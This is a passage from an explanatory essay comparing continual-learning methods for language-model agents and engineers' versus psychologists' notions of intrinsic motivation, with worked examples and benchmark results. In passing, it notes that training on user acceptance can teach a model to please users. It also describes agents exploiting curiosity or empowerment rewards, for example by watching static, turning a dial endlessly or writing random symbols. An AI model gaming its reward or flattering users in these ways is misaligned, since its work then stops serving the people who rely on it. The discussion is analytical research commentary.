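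In another experiment, one model learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in that order. Each skill declined under ordinary fine-tuning once training on the next began, while SDFT let the model keep its earlier skills as it gained new ones. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its mathematical model of reasoning, the teacher's hints confine the changes to a few steps, whereas fine-tuning makes the student follow the teacher's whole path, which drives the probability of conflicting older solutions towards zero.

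SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also depends on the model being good at learning from its context. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with SDFT than with fine-tuning, while one with 7 billion did 4 points better and one with 14 billion did 7 points better. Student models sometimes copied odd phrasing from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. SDFT also did not work well for larger changes, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first.

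*iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's answer as the complete target, which favours new learning the most. Its version lets the developer set how much of the teacher's information the student absorbs. A shop that trusts its finance manager might set this high, while the developer of a public chatbot that learns from strangers would probably set it lower.

### Changing only a few weights

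A developer can also limit the damage by restricting which weights may change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, use a model with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots, each with its own trainable values. The model uses only a few slots for each token. Training can then store new facts in the slots most relevant to them and keep nearly all other weights fixed.

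The method picks slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that distinguish a document. A slot scores highly if the model uses it often on the new material but rarely on other text. Suppose the model reads one slot 50 times on text about the orders table, but in only 2 of 1,000 samples of ordinary text. The slot's score is its number of reads times the natural log of its rarity, 50 × ln(1000/2), or about 311. Another slot is read 60 times on the same text but also in 990 of the 1,000 samples, so it scores only 0.6. Training changes the first slot but not the second, because many other abilities probably depend on the second.

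Lin and colleagues found that sparse memory finetuning gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting on factual questions than LoRA or training all the weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had already been through ordinary training. The method again caused little forgetting, whereas training all the weights taught the model less and badly damaged its performance on school mathematics problems. Both papers mainly tested facts, which an agent could also look up. It is less clear whether a skill like spotting a suspicious total would fit into a few memory slots.

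### Weights that change at different speeds

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, train the model to predict each part of its context, so that the weights absorb what it has read:

W ← W − η ∇L(W; the latest part of the context)

Earlier training finds starting weights from which such updates work well. The computation needed to generate each token stays constant however long the context is. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the method ran 2.7 times faster than a standard transformer that attends to the whole context. However, test-time training usually changes the weights only temporarily, for the current input. If the program restores the old weights afterwards, the agent retains no more of the cents rule than if it had only read the rule in a prompt.

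*Nested Learning* (2025), from researchers at Google, treats this as one end of a range. In an ordinary transformer, the part that handles context changes with every token, and the stored weights never change after training. The paper proposes a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval C accumulates corrections for C steps and then applies them together:

θ ← θ − Σ η ∇L(θ; x_t), summed over the last C steps

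In a design called Hope, blocks of weights update at different rates, and each block stays fixed between its updates. Blocks that update often can pick up the latest information, while those that update rarely keep what they learned earlier. This only postpones forgetting, because a block of fixed size eventually has to overwrite something.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a phase in which the model takes in no new input. The program computes new weights for a fast block. Before applying them, it adds a small set of weights to the next, slower block and trains only those, so that the model will still give its old outputs after the fast block changes. A second stage, called dreaming, builds on SEAL. The model generates its own training material and receives a reward when the material improves its performance. Anthropic's dreaming, by contrast, rewrites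 text and does not change the weights.

On the reading test from the SEAL experiments, the best version scored 48.9 per cent, compared with 46.7 for SEAL. Without dreaming, its score fell to 35.7, so most of the benefit came from the study material. On the visual puzzles it scored 80 per cent, compared with 72.5 for SEAL, but with eight puzzles and five attempts at each, the difference would be only three successes in 40 attempts.

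The more impressive result involved translating two languages that were not in the model's training data, Manchu and Kalamang. An ordinary model that learned both in sequence from its context lost most of what it had gained, but the version with three consolidation stages translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. These were small research models, though, and the method adds active weights with every sleep phase.

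### Learning from what users do

Reinforcement learning in production uses people's reactions as rewards. Cursor's model, which learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, is the clearest commercial example. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

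and training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If one of four sales reports is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the right report and −0.58 for each of the others. If a hurried manager approves a wrong report and rejects the right one, the same calculation trains the model to repeat the mistake.

This scheme is hard to apply to real use. A user normally sees one answer, not four, so the firm needs something else to compare it with, such as the average reward for similar requests. Rewards also go out of date as the weights change. Zweiger and colleagues dealt with this problem in SEAL by always collecting fresh results from the current model, but a firm would have to release new weights often to do the same. People also sometimes accept wrong suggestions, so training on acceptance can teach a model to please its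 users and may also shape its goals.

As of late 2026, no leading AI company appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change continuously in use. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, written by two of the sleep paper's authors and dated 27 October, says that language models "remain largely static" once deployed. In mid-November, Forrester (2026), in *Google's Next Update Won't Touch the Index, and Nobody Will Announce It*, was still discussing what would happen if Google shipped the method. Cursor's model does a much narrower job, and the accept-or-reject signal suits that job unusually well.

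### Eight methods under one protocol

Most of these results come from the people who invented each method, on tests they chose. Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on the same tasks, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. They define continual learning as growing more competent as the world changes, and distinguish new domains from changes within a domain over time.

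| Method | What happens after each stage |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A program rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | The model adds lessons to a playbook |
| SFT | Training moves all the weights towards the given answers |
| SDFT | The same, with a pull towards the previous stage's model |
| GRPO | Training favours attempts that beat others at the same task |
| SDPO | Training favours the model's high-scoring attempts over its low-scoring ones |
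| Cartridges | Training compresses the material into a reusable prefix, with the model frozen |
| In-place TTT | Some weights adapt to each input and then reset |

If R(i, j) is the accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, and there are K stages, the protocol measures

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k)

forward transfer = average of R(k−1, k) − R(0, k)

The first is negative if the model forgets. The second shows whether earlier stages helped with a stage the model hasn't trained on yet.

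The model trained on three new domains in turn (tool use, finance questions and biology), with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved by almost 40 per cent on finance while training on it, but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE rose and fell in a similar way but was slightly more stable. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three domains. SDPO ended above its starting scores in finance and biology. Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed flat or got worse.

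Some of the apparent forgetting may be due to answer format. Each domain required its own style of answer, and a correct answer in the wrong style scored zero. A prompt tuned for biology could therefore ruin the finance score without the model losing any knowledge of finance.

**Facts that change.** When facts change, a learner has to give up old answers, so one that never forgets is at a disadvantage. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for assuming that a lifelong learner should retain everything. Harrington and colleagues tested a model on facts that changed between four snapshots of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and on facts that stayed the same. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on how many words it shared with the correct one.

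GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 by the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With SDFT, the score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on the changed facts by 1.6 points on average and 6.2 at best, without a matching loss on the unchanged facts. Cartridges ended 0.8 points below the untrained model on average.

But the test data were poor. Many Wikipedia edits only change the formatting, and some questions had no single right answer. One question asked for São Paulo's twin city and listed Buenos Aires as the answer, though São Paulo has several. When the researchers kept only real changes to facts with one clear answer, and gave credit for partly correct answers, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared. Models trained with SFT and SDFT now kept those facts but didn't learn the new ones. Models trained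 with GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that SDFT is slow to correct old facts, but not that it corrupts others. Even the slowness may not apply to SDFT as Shenfeld and colleagues designed it. Their teacher is the model with a worked answer in its context, which pulls the student towards the new information. Harrington and colleagues instead used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards what it had learned earlier.

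In a test of learning from weak and noisy signals, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020, starting from about 50 per cent accuracy. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, because share prices often move for reasons unrelated to the report, and the algorithm then reinforces the wrong answer. GEPA and ACE also did worse on future years. Cartridges, which had helped little in other tests, stayed at 55 to 58 per cent accuracy throughout.

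SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent. But each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end of the sequence only one future year was left. If the 62 per cent comes from that year alone, it means 31 correct answers out of 50, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time.

The last test used chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. For example, an agent might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular email. With an ACE playbook, the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains rose from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Qwen-8B could not complete any chain longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger model's successful runs. It then completed 40 per cent of three-step chains, 20 per cent of five-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains.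 Both results are limited evidence of learning from experience, because the playbook was not tested on a separate set of chains and the smaller model learned from another agent's experience.

GRPO was the best of the weight-changing methods at updating facts but among the worst when rewards were noisy. The prompt methods learned fast but didn't retain what they learned. These rankings could easily change with a stronger model or more training. Each stage had only about 16 training steps, and the researchers warn against treating the rankings as final.

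### Is only a change of weights real learning?

The sceptical view depends partly on what "learning" means. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls "in-context learning" a misnomer if learning requires a permanent update of the system. That may be true of a conversation that the harness deletes, but notes saved to a file remain after the conversation is gone.

The experiments count against using weight changes as the test of continual learning, because such changes are neither sufficient nor necessary for lasting improvement. Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on passages, which changed its weights, but it learned almost nothing. In-place TTT changes weights and then discards the changes. The Gmail agent, which used a playbook, and every combination of model and memory on Continual Learning Bench improved with frozen weights.

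A more modest claim is that some kinds of learning need weight changes. Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of the situations they tested, and the three-domain experiment gives that conclusion some support. But in that experiment, GEPA and ACE each carried a single prompt or playbook from one domain to the next. The model never had a searchable store with separate notes for each domain, the arrangement that helped Cheng and colleagues' agents most. For facts, Shenfeld and colleagues found that putting the right article in the prompt worked at least as well as any training.

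The case for changing the weights is stronger for skills. Qwen-8B's success rate on three-step tasks rose from zero to 40 per cent, and it is hard to imagine a note doing the same for so small a model. None of these experiments required a model to master a whole new field, so they don't test the argument that no set of notes could teach linear algebra to a model that had not been trained on it.

### Combining notes and weights

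In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should learn both by storing memories and by updating their weights. They describe a core model with a working memory, roughly the context, and a long-term memory that stores facts and experiences. During use, the agent learns by writing to the long-term memory and retrieving from it. Occasionally, when it has accumulated enough experience and has no task, it trains the core model by replaying what it has stored.

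Dorovatas and colleagues argue that updating the weights and relying on memory can each make up for the other's weaknesses. Frequent weight updates cause forgetting and can make training unstable. With frozen weights, an agent runs into the limits of memory and context, and the model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work. Rare updates leave time to select the material and test the result. They want the core model to learn the general lessons that many notes have in common rather than memorise the notes.

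This fits the experiments fairly well. Notes suit facts that may change, and weight updates suit skills that stay useful across many tasks. Updating the weights rarely also means the model needs certifying less often. SDFT is one way to train the content of notes into the weights, since its teacher can be the same model with the notes in its context. After a year of corrected reports, the shop could train the model in the habit those reports share, checking an unfamiliar column against a receipt before adding it up.

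The proposal is still a design, and no experiment has shown that the combination beats either part alone. Consolidation could also make errors harder to remove, because the weights contain no line of text that someone could delete. Dorovatas and colleagues say that engineers could write rules for deciding which lessons are stable enough to move into the weights, or the model could learn to decide. They treat an agent's ability to direct its own learning as a separate research problem.

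## Intrinsic motivation and external reward

Sceptics start from the premise that learning driven by curiosity, emotion and long-term goals differs in kind from optimising an external reward. For curiosity, much of the dispute arises because psychologists and engineers use "intrinsic motivation" to mean different things.

### Doing something for its own sake

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) gives the usual psychological definition of intrinsic motivation, which is doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence. A student who does mathematics homework because the problems are interesting is intrinsically motivated, while a classmate who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated, though both may work equally hard. The first student may also find history dull, so intrinsic motivation depends on the activity as well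 as the person.

Psychologists first used the idea of intrinsic motivation to explain animal behavior. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount similar findings about rats in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Two observations count against the theory that animals explore only because exploring has led to food before. Young children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a connection. A learned reward also stops motivating behavior unless it keeps leading to the original reward, but animals continue to explore even when exploring doesn't lead to food.

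The standard laboratory measure of intrinsic motivation is called free choice. An experimenter gives people a task, with a reward for some of them, then says the work is over and leaves each person alone with the task and some distractions. The measure is how long the person then spends on the task, because they no longer have any other reason to do it. Ryan and Deci cite a meta-analysis in which nearly every kind of expected, tangible reward for performance reduced intrinsic motivation. Deadlines and threats also reduced it. Ryan and Deci think this happens because people come to feel that someone else controls what they are doing.

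### Inside and outside, means and ends

"Intrinsic" and "internal" mean different things, although an agent can compute a curiosity signal for itself, whereas users or tests supply external reward. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, come from inside the animal. Curiosity also depends on things outside the animal, such as the puzzle that Harlow's monkeys needed. A student who studies to avoid feeling guilty has an internal reason, but Ryan and Deci class it as extrinsic because relief from guilt is separable from studying. Location matters even less for a computer program, since moving the code that calculates a reward to another server wouldn't change what the agent learns.

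Intrinsic motivation is also different from having a final goal, which is something a person wants for its own sake. A parent may work overtime to pay for a child's medicine. The child's health is a final goal, but the overtime is extrinsically motivated. Conversely, an activity can be useful even if nobody does it for that reason. Children don't play in order to survive to adulthood, although play helps them do so.

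A goal can also be one's own without being intrinsic. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) describes four kinds of extrinsic motivation, from least to most autonomous: obeying threats and rewards, acting out of guilt, endorsing an activity's value, and fitting the activity in with one's other values. A medical student who finds anatomy boring but studies it to become a surgeon is near the autonomous end, because the decision to become a surgeon is the student's own even though the studying is purely instrumental. An agent that enjoyed nothing might therefore still have goals of its own, and sceptics need a separate argument against that possibility.

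Engineers define the term differently. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes in its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. That seems too broad, because a robot that can read its own battery gauge could reward itself for recharging, which is more like eating than play. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, defines an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever they are about. This narrower definition excludes recharging but includes seeking surprise, because anything can be surprising.

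### Signals an engineer can compute

In practice, engineers usually add the two kinds of reward together:

r = r(external) + β · r(intrinsic)

β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. The addition helps most when external reward is rare. If an agent in a large maze gets a reward only at the exit, it has nothing to learn from until it stumbles on the exit by chance. An intrinsic reward gives it a reason to try new corridors in the meantime.

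The simplest choice for r(intrinsic) is prediction error. The agent has a model f that predicts its next observation o′ from the present observation o and its action a, and the reward is the size of the mistake:

r(intrinsic) = ‖o′ − f(o, a)‖²

Suppose an agent is rewarded by its squared prediction error, and it has to predict whether a lever will open a door, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It starts by predicting 0.5, so its error is 0.25. If the lever always works, the prediction soon approaches 1, the error falls toward 0, and the lever stops providing reward. If the agent tosses a fair coin instead, the best possible prediction is 0.5, so the error is 0.25 on every toss and the agent can collect that reward indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that stays in front of a television showing static.

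The agent needs to distinguish uncertainty that more experience would reduce from uncertainty that it would not. Information gain does this directly. It measures how far the data D have moved the agent's beliefs about θ, the workings of its environment:

information gain = KL( p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If an agent thinks a lever is equally likely to open the left door or the right one, pulling it once gives the agent 1 bit of information. A second pull gives it none, and neither does tossing a coin that it already knows to be fair. The drawback is that the agent has to maintain a probability distribution over possible models of the world, which is hard to do for anything as complex as a camera image.

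Learning progress is cheaper, because it needs only the change in the model's error:

r(intrinsic) = expected error before the last update − error after it

The error in predicting the coin stays the same, so the coin produces no reward. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) built a version of this reward that uses the logarithm of the error. Comparing the model with a single earlier version can give a negative result even when the model has learned something, so they trained a second network to estimate the earlier model's average error. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that if either is zero, so is the other.

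They then compared methods on a simulated car in a valley, measuring how much of the space of positions and speeds each one explored. In one version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random observations. A method based on prediction error covered 90.9 per cent of the space without this noise and only 12.8 per cent with it. Learning progress fell from 76.5 to 67.0 per cent, which made it the most robust method, but several others explored more without noise. Its lead with noise was also small. A method that rewards disagreement among several models reached 61.0 per cent, and the results for learning progress varied by about 15 points between runs.

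Empowerment rewards control instead of knowledge. The empowerment of a situation s is the largest amount of information that an agent's action A can carry about the next state S′:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where the maximum is over the agent's possible ways of choosing actions. In Belikov's example, an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. From the central square, the four moves lead to four different squares, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, where two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, there are only three possible outcomes, or 1.58 bits. If the agent's moves had no effect on where it went, the empowerment would be 0, so noise has no attraction.

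The number of steps also matters. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons twice, and a light comes on only if the two choices differ. An agent that looks at each choice separately, with no record of the other, may find that it has no influence on the light, even though over two steps it has full control, or 1 bit.

Empowerment has a problem similar to the noisy television. A dial that can be set to any of 1,024 positions with a single action is worth 10 bits, so the agent may keep turning it indefinitely. Belikov describes a similar failure with a robot that can write in a notebook. What it writes stays there and reveals which actions it took, so the robot can maximise its reward by writing random symbols. A hundred random letters would be worth 470 bits, far more than a useful note that the robot has good reason to word in a particular way. Anyone using empowerment to motivate an agent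 with a notes file would have to prevent this.

Belikov doubts that a better formula would cure such fixations, since people can also get hooked on video games. People eventually stop because they need to eat, so Belikov proposes giving agents a limited supply of energy. If low energy made an agent's movements unreliable, its empowerment would fall, and it would have a reason to leave the dial and recharge. Belikov describes this as a proposed experiment and reports no results.

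### Three goals and five signals

These signals can send the same agent in different directions. Suppose the online shop's agent practises three tasks, and its success rates before and after practice are as follows:

- adding up the week's sales: 95 per cent, then 95 per cent
- guessing the exact number of orders tomorrow: 0 per cent, then 0 per cent
- matching refunds to bank payments: 30 per cent, then 50 per cent

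This example compares which task an agent should practise next under external reward, prediction error and empowerment. For external reward, we assume that each success earns 1 point. For prediction error, we assume that the agent's model predicts success on every attempt, so every failure is an error. For empowerment, we assume that the agent can either attempt the task or leave it alone, and that the task never gets done unless the agent attempts it.

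| Signal | Sales total | Order guess | Refunds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External reward | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | Sales total |
| Prediction error | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Order guess |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Refunds |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.32 | Sales total |
| Information gain | near 0 | near 0 | above 0 | Refunds |

External reward keeps the agent on a task it can already do. Rewarding empowerment has the same effect, because a sales total is the result the agent can most reliably bring about. Rewarding prediction error leads it to a task it will never learn, while rewarding learning progress leads it to the refunds, which is probably what a good manager would choose.

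The results depend on the assumptions, though. If the agent instead predicted its chance of success, certain failure would produce no prediction error. Its expected squared error would be p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This gives 0.05, 0 and 0.25 for the three tasks, so prediction error would also favour the refunds. Signals based on competence vary too. According to *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, some models motivate an agent most when its chance of success is low, which would favour the order guess, and others when that chance is rising.

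The row for information gain is correct only if a flat success rate means the agent is learning nothing, which is not always true. Suppose the second task were opening an archive with an unknown four-digit code. After 5,000 failed attempts, the agent would have ruled out half the codes and gained 1 bit of information, but its success rate would still be zero. A reward for learning progress, measured by success rate, would give it no reason to continue. Much of science is more like the archive task than the order guess, because failed attempts rule out possibilities.

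Learning progress is also hard to measure. If the agent made 20 attempts at the refunds before practice and 20 after, the rise from 30 to 50 per cent would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so it could easily be luck. With 100 attempts each time, the standard error would be about 7 points. An agent that can make only a few attempts may therefore choose tasks on which it isn't improving. The agent also needs a source of tasks, and some agents generate their own goals and then use learning progress to choose between them.

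### Is curiosity just another reward?

One side of the debate over premise 1 says yes. The general form of this view is the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If so, whether an agent is intrinsically motivated depends on which signal it maximises.

*Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) cites critics of the hypothesis who argue that it can't account for some preferences. Suppose an agent visits two rooms, can turn left or right in each, and should make the same turn in both. If rewards depend only on the room and the turn, then preferring left-left to left-right means that turning left must bring more reward in the second room, but preferring right-right to right-left means that turning right must bring more reward there. This contradiction disappears if the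 reward can depend on what the agent did earlier. Curiosity also needs a reward that depends on the past, because what is surprising depends on what the agent has already seen.

Singh and colleagues add an account of where such rewards come from. They separate fitness, which is how well an agent's life goes by an outside standard such as the number of meals eaten, from the reward function that the agent learns from. Evolution can be seen as a search for the reward function r that leads to the highest fitness F on average:

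r* = argmax E[ F(h) ]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random. The best r need not be F itself.

In one experiment, the agent was a simulated bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. It could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The researchers searched over rewards that combined eating with a term for doing something it hadn't done recently:

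r = β₁ · (has just eaten) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the other term. Over 10,000 steps, a bird with this reward ate an average of 408.7 worms. A bird rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1, fewer than the 60.5 eaten by a bird that moved at random. It got stuck because it planned as if worms would reappear where it had found them before.

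A second experiment produced something like play. The agent moved around a grid with two boxes, and in one version no food appeared for the first half of its lifetime. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized the agent slightly less for opening a box while hungry than for being hungry otherwise, so it kept opening the boxes while they were empty. When food appeared, the agent had already learned to go to the boxes and open them.

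Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, because some rewarding activities, such as eating, lead to evolutionary success fairly directly, while others, such as play, do so less directly. Their argument shows convincingly that curiosity could arise as a built-in reward. It doesn't quite show that the psychologists' distinction is one of degree, because that distinction depends on whether a person does an activity for its own satisfaction, not on how directly the activity leads to evolutionary success. A person who eats a peach purely for the taste does so for its own satisfaction, even though eating is closely tied to survival.

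The other side says that a curiosity bonus only imitates intrinsic motivation. Franceschelli and Musolesi, who call such bonuses synthetic, don't spell out every step, but the argument seems to need these premises:

1. To be intrinsically motivated is to be interested in the task itself.
2. A curiosity bonus rewards a by-product of the task, such as surprise, that other activities could supply equally well.
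3. The agent therefore does the task for the sake of the bonus, which is a separable consequence.
4. A designer chose the bonus to serve the designer's own ends.

The weak point is the step from 2 to 3. By the same reasoning, someone who does crosswords for pleasure would not be intrinsically motivated, and neither would anyone else. Ryan and Deci avoid this by counting satisfactions that are inherent in the activity. Progress at matching refunds is inherent in that sense, since an agent can only make it by getting better at matching refunds. The agent would switch to another task that offered more progress, but people also switch activities when they are bored.

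The fourth premise is true of every designed bonus, but evolution also produced human curiosity because of its effects, and children are still curious. A sceptic can reply that evolution, unlike a designer, has no purposes. Whether this difference matters depends on how a goal's origin affects whose goal it is. The same question arises for any goal learned through reward training.

Both sides' formulas may also leave out felt enjoyment. If intrinsic motivation requires it, calculating a number is not enough, and whether anything in an agent plays the role of feeling is a question about emotion. It is also unclear what a reward function corresponds to in people, which de Font-Reaulx (2026) still treated as a puzzle in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* describes a virtual zebrafish driven by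 the gap between its current model of the world and a fixed one from its natural habitat. The simulation accounted for the explainable variation in the behaviour and brain activity of real zebrafish larvae, although the researchers had not trained it on either. This supports the idea that a computed signal can serve the same function as an animal's drive, but it can't show that the simulation feels enjoyment.

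### Tests that could separate the two views

Researchers could start with the free-choice measure, removing the external reward, offering some distractions, and seeing what the agent does. An agent trained only on external reward would have no reason to continue the task. It would have to keep learning during the test, though, because with frozen weights it might continue out of habit. An agent with a working curiosity signal would continue for as long as the task remained interesting, which would meet the psychologists' standard for intrinsic motivation.

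Switching off the curiosity signal too would not have shown whether the agent was intrinsically motivated. It would be like disabling the reward system in a person's brain, after which they might stop doing crosswords even if they had been interested in them.

A substitution test is more telling. The researcher offers the agent an easier source of the same signal that is unrelated to the task, such as static for an agent that seeks surprise or a dial for one that seeks control. If the agent abandons the task at once, it was interested in the signal, but if it continues, the sceptic's second premise looks false for that agent. Some people would fail this test, as slot machines show, but many will turn down an easier amusement to finish a problem they care about.

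The undermining effect provides another test of the simple formula, which adds intrinsic and external rewards together. Suppose two groups practise a task equally, one with an external reward and one without, and then the reward stops. Under this formula, the rewarded group has learned to value the task more, so it should do the task more often at first and equally often after it adjusts. The experiments that Ryan and Deci cite found that rewarded people do it less often than unrewarded people, so the formula is evidently incomplete as a model of human motivation. An agent that showed the human pattern would have more than a bonus added to its reward, perhaps some representation of who is in control, but the pattern wouldn't prove that the agent was interested in the task.

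Ryan and Deci's other common measure is to ask people how much they enjoyed a task. This is of little use for language models because they have learned from a great deal of human writing about enjoyment.

As worded, premise 1 is hard to defend for curiosity. A curious learner can be optimising a reward, and Singh and colleagues' bird behaved curiously because it was doing so. A better version would distinguish the two rewards by how they change over time. The shop's reward for a correct sales total is the same every week, whereas the reward for learning how to produce one disappears as the agent learns. That difference is important, but it is between two kinds of reward, and engineers can build both.

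### What these signals add to continual learning

A reward that shifts as the learner improves seems well suited to continual learning, and some evidence suggests it helps. The agent in the boxes experiment used a period without food to prepare for one with food. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* reports that intrinsic rewards learned over many lifetimes can carry over to environments that work differently and to different learning agents. Hou and colleagues also tested learning progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are so rare that most such methods never score. Their agent began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for an older curiosity method. The agent's intrinsic reward faded as it exhausted the area it knew and rose sharply when it entered a new one.

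All these agents explore their environments, but a continual learner also has to decide what to keep. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues think existing intrinsic rewards are a "band-aid" for this problem, because the agent still maximises a single number and learns only as much as it needs to do so. In *Minecraft*, for example, an agent that seeks control over its surroundings might build an excellent wooden fortress, but the fortress is no use once the agent moves to a desert. Knowing about materials and building techniques would help it in both places.

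They propose replacing the maximisation of external reward with the curation of knowledge. One part of the agent, the executor, carries out tasks. Another, the curator, maintains a library Z of reusable knowledge and tries to increase its representational empowerment:

RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z)

Here ω is a sequence of edits to the library and Z′ is the resulting library. The formula applies empowerment to the agent's own library. A good library is one that the agent can change in many ways with predictable results. In the paper's example, an agent learning to play melodies has one program for rising notes and another for falling notes, and merges them into a single program that takes the direction as an input. A huge neural network that could produce any melody would score badly, because small changes to it would have unpredictable effects.

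The 2025 proposal by Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues remains close to reward maximisation. The curator aims to maximise representational empowerment, which they call its intrinsic reward. This reward concerns the agent's knowledge rather than its surroundings. The paper included no experiments.

In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), Dai, Gopnik and colleagues tested the idea, beginning with people. Seventy participants had to work out how the temperature, colour and weight of some flasks affected one another. At each step they chose which property to change and whether to observe the results at a coarse, medium or fine level of detail. Fine observations distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium 43 per cent of the time, rising from 35 to 46 per cent over the tasks. Representational empowerment predicted the level of detail they chose better than information gain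 or ordinary empowerment did, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which property they changed. People who chose medium more often also reached more goals, but the correlation was weak, at 0.24.

The researchers then simulated learners that followed each rule and scored how accurately they recovered the causal links in new tasks, where 1 is perfect. Learners that used representational empowerment to choose the level of detail and ordinary empowerment to choose what to change scored 0.70. Those that used information gain for both decisions scored 0.38, close to the 0.37 scored by choosing at random. Those that used ordinary empowerment for both scored only 0.12. They always chose the finest detail, because more distinguishable values mean more states to control. The same weakness leads an agent to fixate on a dial. The choice of detail mattered more than the choice of what to change.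 Switching to information gain for the level of detail lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.43, while switching to it for what to change lowered the score only to 0.60.

The experiment closest to LLM-based agents used two kinds of simple grid world. In BabyAI, the agent fetches objects and unlocks doors, and the other was based on the video game *Zelda*. A language model proposed concepts and rules for planning, such as "get the key, then proceed". The curator couldn't calculate representational empowerment for such an open-ended set of ideas, so it used an approximation. For a proposed rule σ and a current model M, the score was

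V(σ) = q · Σ [ p(g | M with σ) − p(g | M) ] − λc

where q is the estimated probability that the rule is valid, p(g | M) is the success rate on a test goal g that was previously out of reach, and λc is a charge for the space the rule takes up. Suppose a rule about keys has q = 0.9 and raises success on two such goals from 0 to 0.8 and 0.6. With a charge of 0.3, its score is 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.3 = 0.96, and the curator keeps it. A rule for picking up an object on one particular square might add only 0.3 on a single goal. It would score −0.03, and the curator would drop it even though it works.

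Dai and colleagues compared the curator with four other methods. PPO is a standard algorithm that learns from external reward. Motif adds an intrinsic reward based on a language model's preferences. WorldCoder writes and keeps extending a program that models the world. Hoarder is the curator without its selection rule, so it keeps every proposal that proves reliable. The table shows average success rates over three runs, on levels from earlier in training and on new ones.

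| Method | Earlier levels, BabyAI | Earlier levels, Zelda | New levels, Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Motif | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| WorldCoder | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Hoarder | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Curator | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

On new BabyAI levels, the curator succeeded 47 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for Hoarder and 1 per cent for PPO. The curator also used fewer tokens than WorldCoder (5.1 million against 6.5 million in BabyAI), and its library was less than half the size of WorldCoder's. WorldCoder did better on one measure, moving from each *Zelda* level to the next.

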